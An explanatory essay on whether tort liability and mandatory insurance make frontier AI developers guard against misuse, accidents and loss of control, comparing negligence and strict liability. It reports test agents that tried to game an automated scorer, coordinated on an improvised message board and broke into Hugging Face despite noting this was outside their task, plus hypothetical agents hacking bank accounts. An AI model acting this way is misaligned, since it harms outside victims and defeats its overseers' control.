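# Developer liability and mandatory insurance as safeguards against AI harm of any cause

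## How liability makes a developer pay for risk

Developer liability is the legal responsibility of a company that builds an AI model to pay for the harm the model does to other people. The most important companies here are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The United States regulates their work lightly. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that, until this changes, the law governing the risks from their models will largely be tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract and lets an injured person sue for money. Some reformers want to go further than existing tort law by making developers pay even when they were careful, pay extra when a small accident reveals the danger of a large one, or carry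 insurance. Existing liability and these reforms both assume that a company will spend money to prevent harm if it expects to pay for it.

When a company sells access to a model, the price reflects what the deal is worth to the company and the customer, but not the harm it might do to others. If the model injures someone else, that person bears the loss unless the law makes the company pay. Economists call this a negative externality, and pollution is the textbook case. *The Case for AI Liability*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025), points out that customers have some protection even without a lawsuit because they can switch to a competitor. A stranger whose bank account is emptied by a model lacks that protection because they were never a customer.

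A company deciding on a precaution needs a way to count harm that may not happen. The usual measure is expected harm, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives the example of a 10% chance of having to pay $100,000. This risk counts the same as a certain payment of $10,000, because someone who faced it repeatedly would pay an average of $10,000 each time.

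Shavell's basic model of precaution applies to an AI developer with little change. Suppose a new model might cause an accident that costs strangers $100 million. If the developer releases the model without safety testing, the chance of the accident is 15%. Moderate testing costs $3 million and reduces the chance to 10%. Thorough testing costs $6 million and reduces it to 8%. The table shows the results in millions of dollars. Its last three columns show the developer's expected total cost for testing and damages under three legal rules.

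| Testing | Cost of testing | Expected harm | Total cost to everyone | Developer pays: no liability | Developer pays: strict liability | Developer pays: negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10 | 13 | 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Thorough | 6 | 8 | 14 | 6 | 14 | 6 |

Moderate testing is best for society as a whole. The first $3 million spent on testing reduces expected harm by $5 million, but the next $3 million reduces it by only $2 million. The best level of care therefore allows some accidents that more testing would prevent. A developer that faces no liability will skip testing, because testing costs it money and saves it nothing. Once it has to pay for the harm, its costs match society's, and it chooses moderate testing out of self-interest. These figures are invented, and nobody has good ones for a frontier model.

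### What the injured person must prove

Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the plaintiff (the person who sues) in a negligence case must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed them a duty, that the defendant breached it, that the plaintiff suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. Duty is rarely hard to prove when a model does physical damage, because everyone owes reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk. Courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial loss.

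To prove causation, a victim must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link was direct enough for the defendant to have reasonably anticipated the result. With AI, even the first requirement can defeat a good claim. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses a model to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone whose AI it was.

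Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Courts treat the breach of a safety statute, or a departure from the industry's own standards, as strong evidence of it. In principle, a court compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it removes, as in the table, but it can easily get this wrong after the event. Harvard's *Legal Theory*, an online primer, gives the example of a $10,000 house fire whose expected cost beforehand was only $100. A judge who looked only at the fire would call a neighbour careless for not spending $9,999 to prevent it. In practice, courts also examine only some of a defendant's choices. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, Weil observes, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Weil expects courts in AI cases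 likewise to check whether the developer used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a model at all. For now, according to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The law applies this rule mainly to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. In the table, strict liability and negligence both lead the developer to moderate testing (the negligence column assumes that courts set reasonable care at that level). This testing costs $3 million and leaves $10 million of expected harm, which the developer bears under strict liability and strangers bear under negligence. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, shows that a careful developer under negligence will therefore engage in the activity too much.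 Suppose a release would earn the developer $8 million before these costs and benefit nobody else. The developer would release the model under negligence, where it pays only $3 million, but not under strict liability, where it would expect to pay $13 million. Holding the model back leaves society $5 million better off. Strict liability is also easier for courts to apply, because they need only measure the harm. Under negligence, they must work out what the right precaution was and whether the defendant took it, and they will tend to leave any precaution they cannot observe out of the standard.

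Products liability is a separate set of rules for commercial sellers. A plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant sold a defective product and that the defect caused an injury, but not that the defendant was careless. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture of strict and negligence-like standards that varies from state to state, which is more accurate than calling it strict, as lawyers often do. Whether an AI model is a "product" remains open. Ramakrishnan adds that even if it is, the doctrine would not cover harm from a model that its developer never sold, such as one that was stolen or used only inside the company.

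A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which cover the loss. For example, $3,000 of property damage leads to a $3,000 payment. Courts can add punitive damages to punish or deter, but they rarely do. Current doctrine requires malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far punitive damages may exceed compensatory damages. Several of the more ambitious proposals for AI depend on the distinction between the two, because courts can award compensatory damages only for harm that has happened.

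### Misuse, accident and loss of control

An AI model can cause harm in different ways, and van der Merwe and colleagues give a hypothetical case of each. In their example of an accident, researchers with no harmful intent test a new model by prompting it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The model does what they ask, but the worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment and damages millions of machines.

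Misuse is harm done by a person who uses a model for a wrongful purpose. For example, a company releases a model without properly checking how criminals might exploit it, and within months a criminal uses it to build a computer worm that he could not have built alone. Loss of control is harm done by a model acting against the intentions of its developer and its user. For instance, a user with no wrongful intent tells a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts to do it.

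Two of these have already happened. Ramakrishnan cites a February 2026 news report of a hacker who used Anthropic's Claude to steal sensitive Mexican data. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a contained testing environment and carried out its own hacking operation against Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that the developer is liable under existing law in all three hypothetical cases for failing to take due care. The victim's loss may be much the same in each, but the developer should have taken different precautions: better containment in the first case, better safeguards against criminals in the second, and in the third a model that does not pursue its task by theft, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

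### Paying for harm or following rules

To order moderate testing in the example above, a government would have to know the figures in the table for every model and every safeguard, and keep them current. A company that only has to obey a rule also has little reason to do more than the rule requires. Liability leaves the choice of safeguard with the developer, which may test more, redesign the model, restrict who can use it or delay its release. In an April 2024 AXRP podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil describes a company that believes releasing its model carries a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. Weil would want the company to wait six months for better tools to understand the model's inner workings, a step no regulator would need to have thought of beforehand.

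Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds that regulation falls short because the regulator lacks information, and liability falls short because some injurers escape suit or cannot pay, so using both is generally better than using either alone. For frontier AI, the first two considerations conflict. Developers know far more about the risk than any agency does, which favours liability, but they could not come close to paying for the worst harms, which favours regulation.

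In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues argued that tort law should fill the gap until the United States has proper regulation, and play a supporting role after that. They saw merits in tort law because courts can judge each case on its facts, while written rules become outdated, and because an industry will find it harder to capture fifty court systems than one agency. They also saw limits. Lawsuits take years and most of them settle, so the law develops slowly. Some harms, such as interference in elections, give no individual a claim. The companies that most underrate their own risks may be the ones that release the most. And a company cannot lose more than it has, so damages beyond the point of bankruptcy give it no further reason to take care. If they had to choose between tort and regulation, they would choose regulation.

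Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied in August that this gets the order wrong. The policy problem is that developers impose risks on others without bearing the cost, and liability addresses this directly. A tax is the usual remedy for an externality and suits carbon dioxide, where the damage per ton is fairly well known but no one can trace a given flood to a particular emitter. With AI, nobody can price the risk of a particular design decision in advance, but the harm will often be traceable to a particular system. To avoid delay, legislatures can write the liability rules before the first big case. Compulsory insurance would put a more cautious party between an overconfident developer and the public. For the largest harms, Weil proposes that courts use punitive damages in smaller cases to charge developers for the catastrophic risk those cases reveal.

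The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Van der Merwe and colleagues want legislatures to strengthen tort law. Weil accepts that direct regulation may be needed for models that anyone can download, and concedes that the punitive scheme fails if smaller accidents that would reveal the danger are unlikely. They mainly disagree about whether a reformed tort law can deal with catastrophe. If it can, the developers' superior knowledge is a strong argument for putting liability first; otherwise, the argument is strong only for moderate harms.

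In September 2024, a few months after the joint article, Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature and that the country should build on tort law instead. By 2026 he held that regulation before harm occurs is urgent, because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging and because liability can discourage companies from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. The second reason is a problem for Weil's side, since the main attraction of liability was that it would draw on the developer's knowledge.

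The first question is whether liability is cause-neutral, meaning that it applies to every cause of harm and so gives a developer the same reason to prevent misuse, accident and loss of control. The second is whether it also applies to the largest harms, which no developer could pay for.

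## Does liability treat misuse and loss of control alike?

Most safety rules are not cause-neutral. Making companies check who their customers are does nothing about a model that breaks out of a test environment, and a standard for test environments does nothing about criminals. Supporters of liability think it can deal with both at once. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A developer owes money because its model harmed someone, whether or not it broke a specific safety rule.
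2. It owes the same amount for the same harm, whatever the cause.
3. To keep its costs down, it will therefore guard against every cause in proportion to the harm it expects from each.
4. That includes causes no legislator foresaw, since nobody has to list them in a statute.

The word "proportion" is a little loose, because a company may spend almost nothing on a huge risk if no known safeguard reduces it.

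A bigger problem is that a company looks at the damages it expects to pay, which can be much less than the harm. Suppose a $2 million filter against criminal users would cut expected harm by $5 million, and $2 million of better containment would cut the expected harm from runaway agents by $3 million. A developer that pays for all harm buys both. Now suppose that victims of misuse recover only 30% of their losses from the developer, while victims of runaway agents recover everything. The filter now saves the developer $1.5 million and costs $2 million, so it buys only the containment, which is the less valuable of the two. (These figures are invented.)

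In general, a developer values a safeguard at the harm it prevents multiplied by the share of that harm the developer would have to pay for. If the share is 80% for every cause, the developer will buy too few safeguards but will still rank them correctly. If the shares differ, it will favor safeguards against the causes for which courts make it pay a larger share. Liability is therefore cause-neutral only if the shares are equal, and in American law they depend on what a victim has to prove.

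The answer matters more now that the federal government is relying on existing law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think liability would work better than new rules. Legal experts are less sure, because few precedents establish who pays for damage caused by a rogue agent or how careful its developer must be.

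### Harm without carelessness

Under negligence, the victim must prove carelessness as well as harm, which is easier for some causes of harm than for others. A developer can guard against criminal users by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring accounts and verifying identities, and a court can ask whether it did so. Nobody has a comparably reliable way to stop a capable model from pursuing its task by improper means. A developer that used every established technique and still lost control of its model would have a good defence, and the victims would bear the loss. Their lawyers would look for an ordinary human mistake, such as a badly isolated test environment or an alert that staff ignored. Negligence therefore gives developers a strong reason to avoid such mistakes, but a weaker one to invent new techniques for controlling models.

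As a partial remedy, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts let the jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone if the model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safety. Products liability already has a similar "malfunction" rule. Ramakrishnan expects that victims of egregious behaviour could usually find evidence of negligence anyway, but finding it costs money, which lowers the settlement they can get and may stop them from suing. The proposal would help most when a model acts on its own. When a model provides something a criminal asked for, a plaintiff would first have to persuade the court that people could legitimately expect the model to refuse.

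A 2025 California statute bars defendants from escaping civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. This particularly helps victims of loss of control, since a developer has little use for that argument when a criminal was directing the AI. Strict liability would also remove the need to prove carelessness, though scholars disagree about whether it should extend to misuse.

### When a criminal comes between

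Suppose a user builds a weapon with a model's help and injures people with it. Because the injuries are physical, the victims can sue the developer for negligence. The developer will argue that the user is responsible. Under the ordinary rule, a deliberate crime can relieve a careless party of liability for the resulting injury, but usually not if the risk of such a crime was what made the conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock can still be liable when a burglar gets in. Frontier developers publish assessments of whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, so they would struggle to claim that such a crime was unforeseeable.

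Courts have nonetheless protected the makers of other dangerous goods. In 1999, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit against companies that made fertiliser of the kind used in the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. In 2001, New York's highest court held that, in marketing and distributing their guns, handgun makers owed no duty of care to people shot with illegally obtained ones. A developer that runs its model on its own servers is in a weaker position than a fertiliser company, because it can see what the customer is asking for and refuse. It is uncertain whether courts will accept this distinction. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility.

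The victims would also have to prove that the attacker could not have built the weapon without the model, which may be impossible if the same instructions were in a library. Products liability might not help them either. The first court to rule on whether it extends to AI models thought it did, but a model that answers a chemistry question accurately may have no defect. Ramakrishnan sees an advantage in negligence here, because it can also apply when a company carelessly entrusts the wrong person with a dangerous model that works as designed.

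Florida is testing a claim of this sort. In 2026 its attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on ten counts, including negligence, gross negligence and strict liability. The complaint mentions the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. But the shooting is one of what the attorney general calls a "litany of harms", which also includes suicide and addiction among minors. The state also asks the court to stop OpenAI's practices and hold Altman personally liable, so it could win without establishing that a developer must pay for its users' crimes.

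Victims have a harder case if the attacker stole the model. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If an attacker uses stolen weights, the victim cannot rely on products liability. The victim can still claim that the developer's poor security was negligent, but two crimes, the theft and the attack, separate the developer from the victim. Courts have long disagreed about a similar question, whether a driver who leaves the keys in a car must pay when a thief runs someone over. A frontier developer knows its weights are worth stealing, which makes the theft easier to foresee than most car thefts.

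Some developers give away their models' weights, so anyone can download a model, retrain it to remove its safeguards and use it for a crime. Ramakrishnan notes that products liability will not cover many of these releases, since it generally requires a commercial sale or distribution. Where it does apply, the developer can argue that someone else altered the product. A victim suing for negligence can correctly argue that the alteration was foreseeable, since removing safeguards is a common use of open weights. But the developer cannot control the model once it is public, so the victim has to argue that releasing it was careless, and Weil expects courts to avoid that kind of question.

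Open release also makes it harder for victims to get evidence. When a criminal uses a model through a company's website, the company can keep a log of the conversation, and a victim who sues can demand it. The company has no log if he runs the model on his own computer, and the victim may never learn which model he used unless the police seize the machine. The same is true of stolen weights. A developer's expected damages from a given crime are therefore lower if the criminal downloaded the model than if he used it through the website, even though the victim's injury is the same and the developer had less power to stop him.

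### When nobody meant any harm

Suppose a customer gives an AI agent an innocent task and the agent breaks into another company's systems to complete it. The developer has no criminal to blame, although it may try to put part of the blame on the customer. But without a criminal, the victim may have trouble proving the intent that many hacking claims require. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, lets victims sue only if someone intentionally gained access without permission, and it expressly rules out suits over negligently designed software.

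If a human employee had broken in as part of the job, the employer would ordinarily have to pay under vicarious liability, which makes one person answer for another person's tort. A model is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a tort. Some scholars would extend the rule to AI anyway, but Ramakrishnan thinks this raises serious conceptual difficulties for general-purpose models.

This leaves negligence, which mostly excludes purely financial loss. In 2019, for example, the California Supreme Court held that businesses near a huge gas leak at Aliso Canyon could not recover the income they lost when residents moved away. A break-in may cost its victim a lot of money in staff time, investigators' fees and lost business without injuring anyone or damaging property. Victims could argue that corrupted data or disabled servers count as property damage, but they might lose.

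Ramakrishnan calls the result a remedial black hole. In one example, a developer's negligence leads its AI sales agent to defraud a consumer. In another, a carelessly released chatbot talks to a child in a highly sexualised way and causes severe distress. Nobody is liable in either case under existing negligence law, because the developer had no duty to prevent this kind of financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan wants courts to create a duty to take care not to release agents that do things criminal law or intentional tort law would forbid a person to do.

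The gap affects victims of misuse as well as victims of loss of control. If a human fraudster uses a model to empty someone's bank account, the victim can sue the fraudster, who may be untraceable or broke. The rule on financial loss still obstructs a negligence claim against the developer. The developer can expect to pay little in both cases, so its incentive to prevent harm here depends far more on the kind of harm than on the cause.

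A model can also do harm before it has any customers. Companies use their most capable models internally for months, to write code, run experiments and train other models. Products liability again doesn't apply, but negligence does, and Ramakrishnan counts this as one of its main advantages over the alternatives. Negligence would be hard to prove, though, because the company holds all the records and an outsider may not know that its model was responsible.

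### The Hugging Face break-in

A real case in July 2026 combined several of these difficulties. OpenAI was testing unreleased models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that scores agents on how well they can exploit software vulnerabilities. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts.

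OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of their tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents with those tasks began looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They found they could leave messages for each other through a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their own task had no legitimate solution. The agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but they joined in anyway. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for several hours beforehand took part.

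This was loss of control during internal use, since no customer had the models and nobody at OpenAI wanted them to attack anyone. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face closed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and called in outside forensic specialists. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, but was still checking whether the attack had affected customer or partner data. Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, also reported access by OpenAI's agent, according to Fortune (2026). Wijk and colleagues explain that the agents had got into a computing environment rented by one of Modal's customers, but had not breached Modal's own infrastructure.

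None of this involved physical injury, and most of the known cost is labour and fees. A negligence suit by Hugging Face would therefore face the rule that limits recovery for purely financial loss, unless a court treated the compromised machines as damaged property.

Identifying the attacker was another problem. On July 16, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system had attacked it, but not which model was behind the attack. It thought the model might be a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to study and far more technical skill than most victims. OpenAI identified itself five days later, and if it had not, Hugging Face might have had nobody to sue.

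The METR and Redwood investigation would only partly help a plaintiff. OpenAI agreed to its scope, which excluded how well the company's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended and how training had produced the behaviour. A court hearing a negligence claim would ask similar questions about carelessness and damage. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They admit that they weighed the danger of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in. The threat of lawsuits increases that danger, as Ramakrishnan warns, because a company that lets outsiders study an accident also helps future plaintiffs.

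California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and deliberately left out safeguards that its public models have. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint lists other targets, including foreign government databases of health information, and says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

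California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI ran its tests, and rejects the idea of a rogue AI that nobody could have predicted. It accuses OpenAI of ordinary carelessness, which is how one would expect a lawyer to bring loss of control within existing law. If courts accept this argument, a developer cannot excuse itself by saying that what its agents did was new.

But the suit does not ask OpenAI to pay for the harm. The state relies on two California laws, one against unfair and deceptive business practices and one against public nuisances, meaning conditions that endanger the public. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it surrender profits from the allegedly risky practices. The state also seeks civil penalties, which California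 sets by the number of violations. Neither sum depends on Hugging Face's losses from the attack. Surrendering profits is also a weaker deterrent than it sounds, because a company that gives up its gains only when it gets caught still comes out ahead on average.

Florida has also brought a public nuisance claim, in a suit that partly concerns misuse. The same legal theory can evidently cover both a user's crime and a runaway agent. So the claims that apply most easily across different causes are ones that attorneys general bring for the public, and these do not make the developer pay for the harm in the way the economic argument requires.

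OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In a negligence case, this point could help OpenAI if every lab tests models in the same way, because the company can say that it followed industry practice. It could also help the plaintiff, because the attack was foreseeable if every lab knew of the problem. By late November, the press had reported no formal answer from OpenAI, no hearing and no ruling.

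### Harms with no plaintiff

Liability does not cover some harms, whatever their cause. Weil (2024), one of liability's strongest supporters, discusses several in *The limits of liability*. For example, a leading developer might publish details of how it trained a model. Weaker competitors could use them to catch up, and the leaders might respond by moving faster and taking less care. If someone were eventually harmed by a resulting accident or crime, no court would hold the first developer responsible, because the chain of events would be too long. Misinformation and election interference are also unlikely to give anyone a legal claim.

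Liability also does little to reward a developer for making other companies' models safer. Weil points out that safety research is a public good, because once a company publishes a useful technique, everyone can use it. Liability gives a developer a reason to fund research that reduces its own damages, but not the larger amount that would be worthwhile for the whole industry. Weil suggests prizes and subsidies to encourage the additional research.

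Liability is also weaker against governments, which the law often shields from suits. Even a government that gives up its immunity may not respond to liability as a company would, because its officials respond more to political pressure than to damages paid from public funds. Weil expects that liability would lose much of its force if a government took over the leading labs. Foreign developers might also escape liability if they have few assets in the country where the victims live.

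Strictly speaking, these omissions are cause-neutral. A race between developers makes both misuse and loss of control more likely, and nobody is liable for starting it. But neutrality is worth little by itself, since a rule that never made developers pay for harm would also be neutral.

### How much of the argument survives

The claim about unforeseen causes holds up best. Before July 2026, no legislator had written a rule about test agents that organise themselves on an improvised message board, but the duty to take reasonable care already covered them, at least for physical injury. A plaintiff would still have to show that harm of that general kind was foreseeable, but not that anyone had predicted the details.

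A general duty also means that courts don't have to classify each case as misuse or malfunction. In a suit filed against OpenAI in December 2025, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a delusional user to believe that his mother was plotting against him, and that he then killed her. This could be called misuse, because a user committed the crime, or a malfunction, because the model should not have reinforced the delusion. Under negligence law, the court can decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care without settling that question. If legislators create a safe harbour (protection from suits for developers that meet certain conditions) for misuse alone, the classification will affect whether a developer is protected.

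Liability does not treat misuse and loss of control alike, even when the harm is the same. Victims of misuse have to show that the developer is liable despite the criminal's own responsibility, and victims of loss of control may find that no established precaution would have prevented the harm. Nobody has measured how much either obstacle reduces liability, so it is unclear which cause developers have more reason to neglect. The differences by type of harm and mode of release are clearer. A developer faces the most liability risk from a physical injury that a victim can trace to a model it sells and runs on its own servers. It faces less from financial loss, from a copy that leaves no logs, or from a model that only its own staff have used. Newly trained models with the fewest safeguards are often used only by staff.

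## Negligence or strict liability for frontier developers

Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm even when it had used every established safeguard. Some scholars want American courts to impose it by treating frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity. Others reply that this would discourage developers from offering useful services, and that negligence law can cover most of the same cases with a few changes.

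### What makes an activity abnormally dangerous

Courts usually start from the Restatements of Torts, in which the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors, sums up the case law. A Restatement binds a court only if the court adopts it, as many have. The Second Restatement, in a 1977 volume, lists six factors for a judge to weigh:

- whether the activity creates a high risk of harm to people, land or belongings
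- whether the harm is likely to be great
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
- how uncommon the activity is
- whether it is unsuited to the place where it happens
- whether its danger outweighs its value to the community

No single factor is decisive. Most of the factors weigh toward strict liability for blasting near houses, because few people blast and even a careful crew can send rock through a neighbour's roof.

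The Third Restatement (2010) has a narrower test with two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The older test let a judge call a common activity abnormally dangerous if the other factors were bad enough, but under the newer one, common usage rules out strict liability. The official commentary applies this bar even to some activities that only one company performs, such as supplying a town with electricity, because the wires run to nearly every building.

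Under both tests, the defendant is strictly liable only for the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. A blasting company must pay for harm from flying rock even if it was careful, but a pedestrian hit by its truck on the way to the site would have to prove negligence. Likewise, if a court called frontier development abnormally dangerous because of the risk of new pathogens, developers would not become strictly liable for bad tax advice.

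### Would training or releasing a model qualify?

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to dynamite and pet tigers, which are uncommon and endanger other people even when handled carefully. Porcaro (2026), who teaches law at Duke, makes a similar case in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. ("Ultrahazardous" means abnormally dangerous.) Porcaro argues that, by the developers' own account, the models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and the safeguards are imperfect, so some danger remains whatever the developers do. Porcaro suggests that victims could collect the full amount from either the company hosting a model or the person using it.

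OpenAI's July 2026 break-ins are a poor fit for strict liability, though Porcaro calls them a perfect example. Porcaro says OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards. If ordinary containment would have stopped the attack, OpenAI was careless, and a court could find it negligent without using strict liability. The victims also lost mostly time and money, and Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage. A model that could help someone make a pathogen is a better candidate for strict liability. A court would have no accident statistics, but the developers' published risk assessments would be useful evidence for a plaintiff.

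Whether frontier AI is in common usage depends on how a court describes the activity. Only a few companies train frontier models, but the public uses them every day, so a developer could compare itself to an electricity company. Ramakrishnan expects the case for strict liability to weaken further as more developers learn to build models with dangerous capabilities. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's April 2026 prediction that open-source Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. It would be strange to relax the rule for that reason, since a capability does not become safer when more developers have it. Shavell argued in 2018 that confining strict liability to uncommon activities is a mistake.

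Courts have also generally refused to apply this kind of liability to companies that sell dangerous things rather than use them. In a 1985 case about a gun maker, Oregon's supreme court held that the danger must be inherent in the activity and not come from improper use. A developer that releases a model resembles the gun maker, while one that runs a dangerous model on its own computers is closer to the blasting company. Stolen models are harder to classify. In 1978, Alaska's supreme court held companies that stored explosives strictly liable after thieves deliberately blew up the storage site. But that explosion happened where the explosives were kept, whereas someone who steals a model's weights will run them elsewhere.

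### The decision to build or release at all

Economists distinguish how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Negligence law mostly covers how carefully they do it, so a court would not ask whether an SUV driver's trip was worth the risk. Under strict liability, the driver would have to consider that question, because they would pay for any accident on the way.

Weil develops this point for frontier AI in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes. Courts in negligence cases look at marginal precautions, but some harm will come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". In such cases, Weil writes, "negligence doctrine has no purchase", because the developer omitted no reasonable precaution.

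Under negligence, a plaintiff who identifies a missing precaution must also show that it would have helped. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice and the victim proves that the developer skipped some safety tests. The victim must also prove that those tests would have led the developer to fix the model or hold it back. This may be hard because nobody can trace the advice through the model's inner workings. Under strict liability, the victim would only have to prove that the model caused the injury.

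Ramakrishnan replies that Weil misdescribes negligence law. Releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent, even if nothing could have made the model safer. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

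Jurors would probably agree. A judge tells them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, without mentioning the economists' distinction between care and activity. A developer that told them nobody knew how to control its model would risk punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had tried this defence. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to an OpenAI chatbot, sued the company, which answered that it had tested the model thoroughly.

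These precedents show that a court can condemn a release, but not that courts often will. The cricket club won its case because the chance of a ball hitting anyone was so small. A frontier model with millions of satisfied users also differs from a drug that nobody should take. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that courts sometimes dismiss such claims out of deference to legislatures or ordinary social norms. He argues that social norms permit the risks of driving but not the release of a dangerous AI system.

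Whether negligence deters a careless release depends a lot on how well a jury can judge the decision. The developer in the earlier example would earn $8 million from a release, spend $3 million on testing and leave strangers with $10 million of expected harm. A jury that knew these figures would call the release careless, and a developer that expected this would hold the model back. In practice, the jury would have to estimate the chance of an unprecedented accident, mostly from the developer's own evidence, and weigh it against the model's benefits. A blog post from LawAI, a legal research institute, praises liability because it works even when people disagree about how risky AI is. This is truer of strict liability than of negligence, because the jury in a negligence case about a release has to settle that disagreement.

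Ramakrishnan answers the point about the missing precaution by arguing that courts relax the rules of proof when those rules would defeat a whole class of good claims. For example, if a company failed to warn of a danger, courts may presume that the victim would have heeded the warning. Judge Guido Calabresi went further in a 1998 case about a prescription drug overdose. He wrote that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. In another case, a captain did not turn back for a missing sailor last seen more than five hours earlier. The court ordered full damages even though nobody could show that a search would have saved him.

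Decisions like these would help someone injured by an untested model only if the judge is willing to follow them, and usually only if there is strong evidence that the developer was careless. Under strict liability, a victim would still have to show that the model contributed to the harm. Ramakrishnan suspects that when evidence of this is unclear, judges would still be influenced by how badly the developer had behaved.

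### Benefits the developer cannot charge for

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes a developer pay for all the harm its models cause, but the developer receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Strict liability for all misuse would make the developer pay for the theft, a result Ramakrishnan thinks virtually no court would accept.

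Ramakrishnan's medical example is a chatbot that helps doctors with diagnosis. It suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and the patient dies. If the developer has to pay for every such death, it may withdraw a service that saves lives overall. He is more open to strict liability if the chatbot invents something plainly false. In another version, a developer gives a university a copy of its model, and the university carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases. Under general strict liability, the original developer would have to pay for the university's mistakes and might stop sharing its models.

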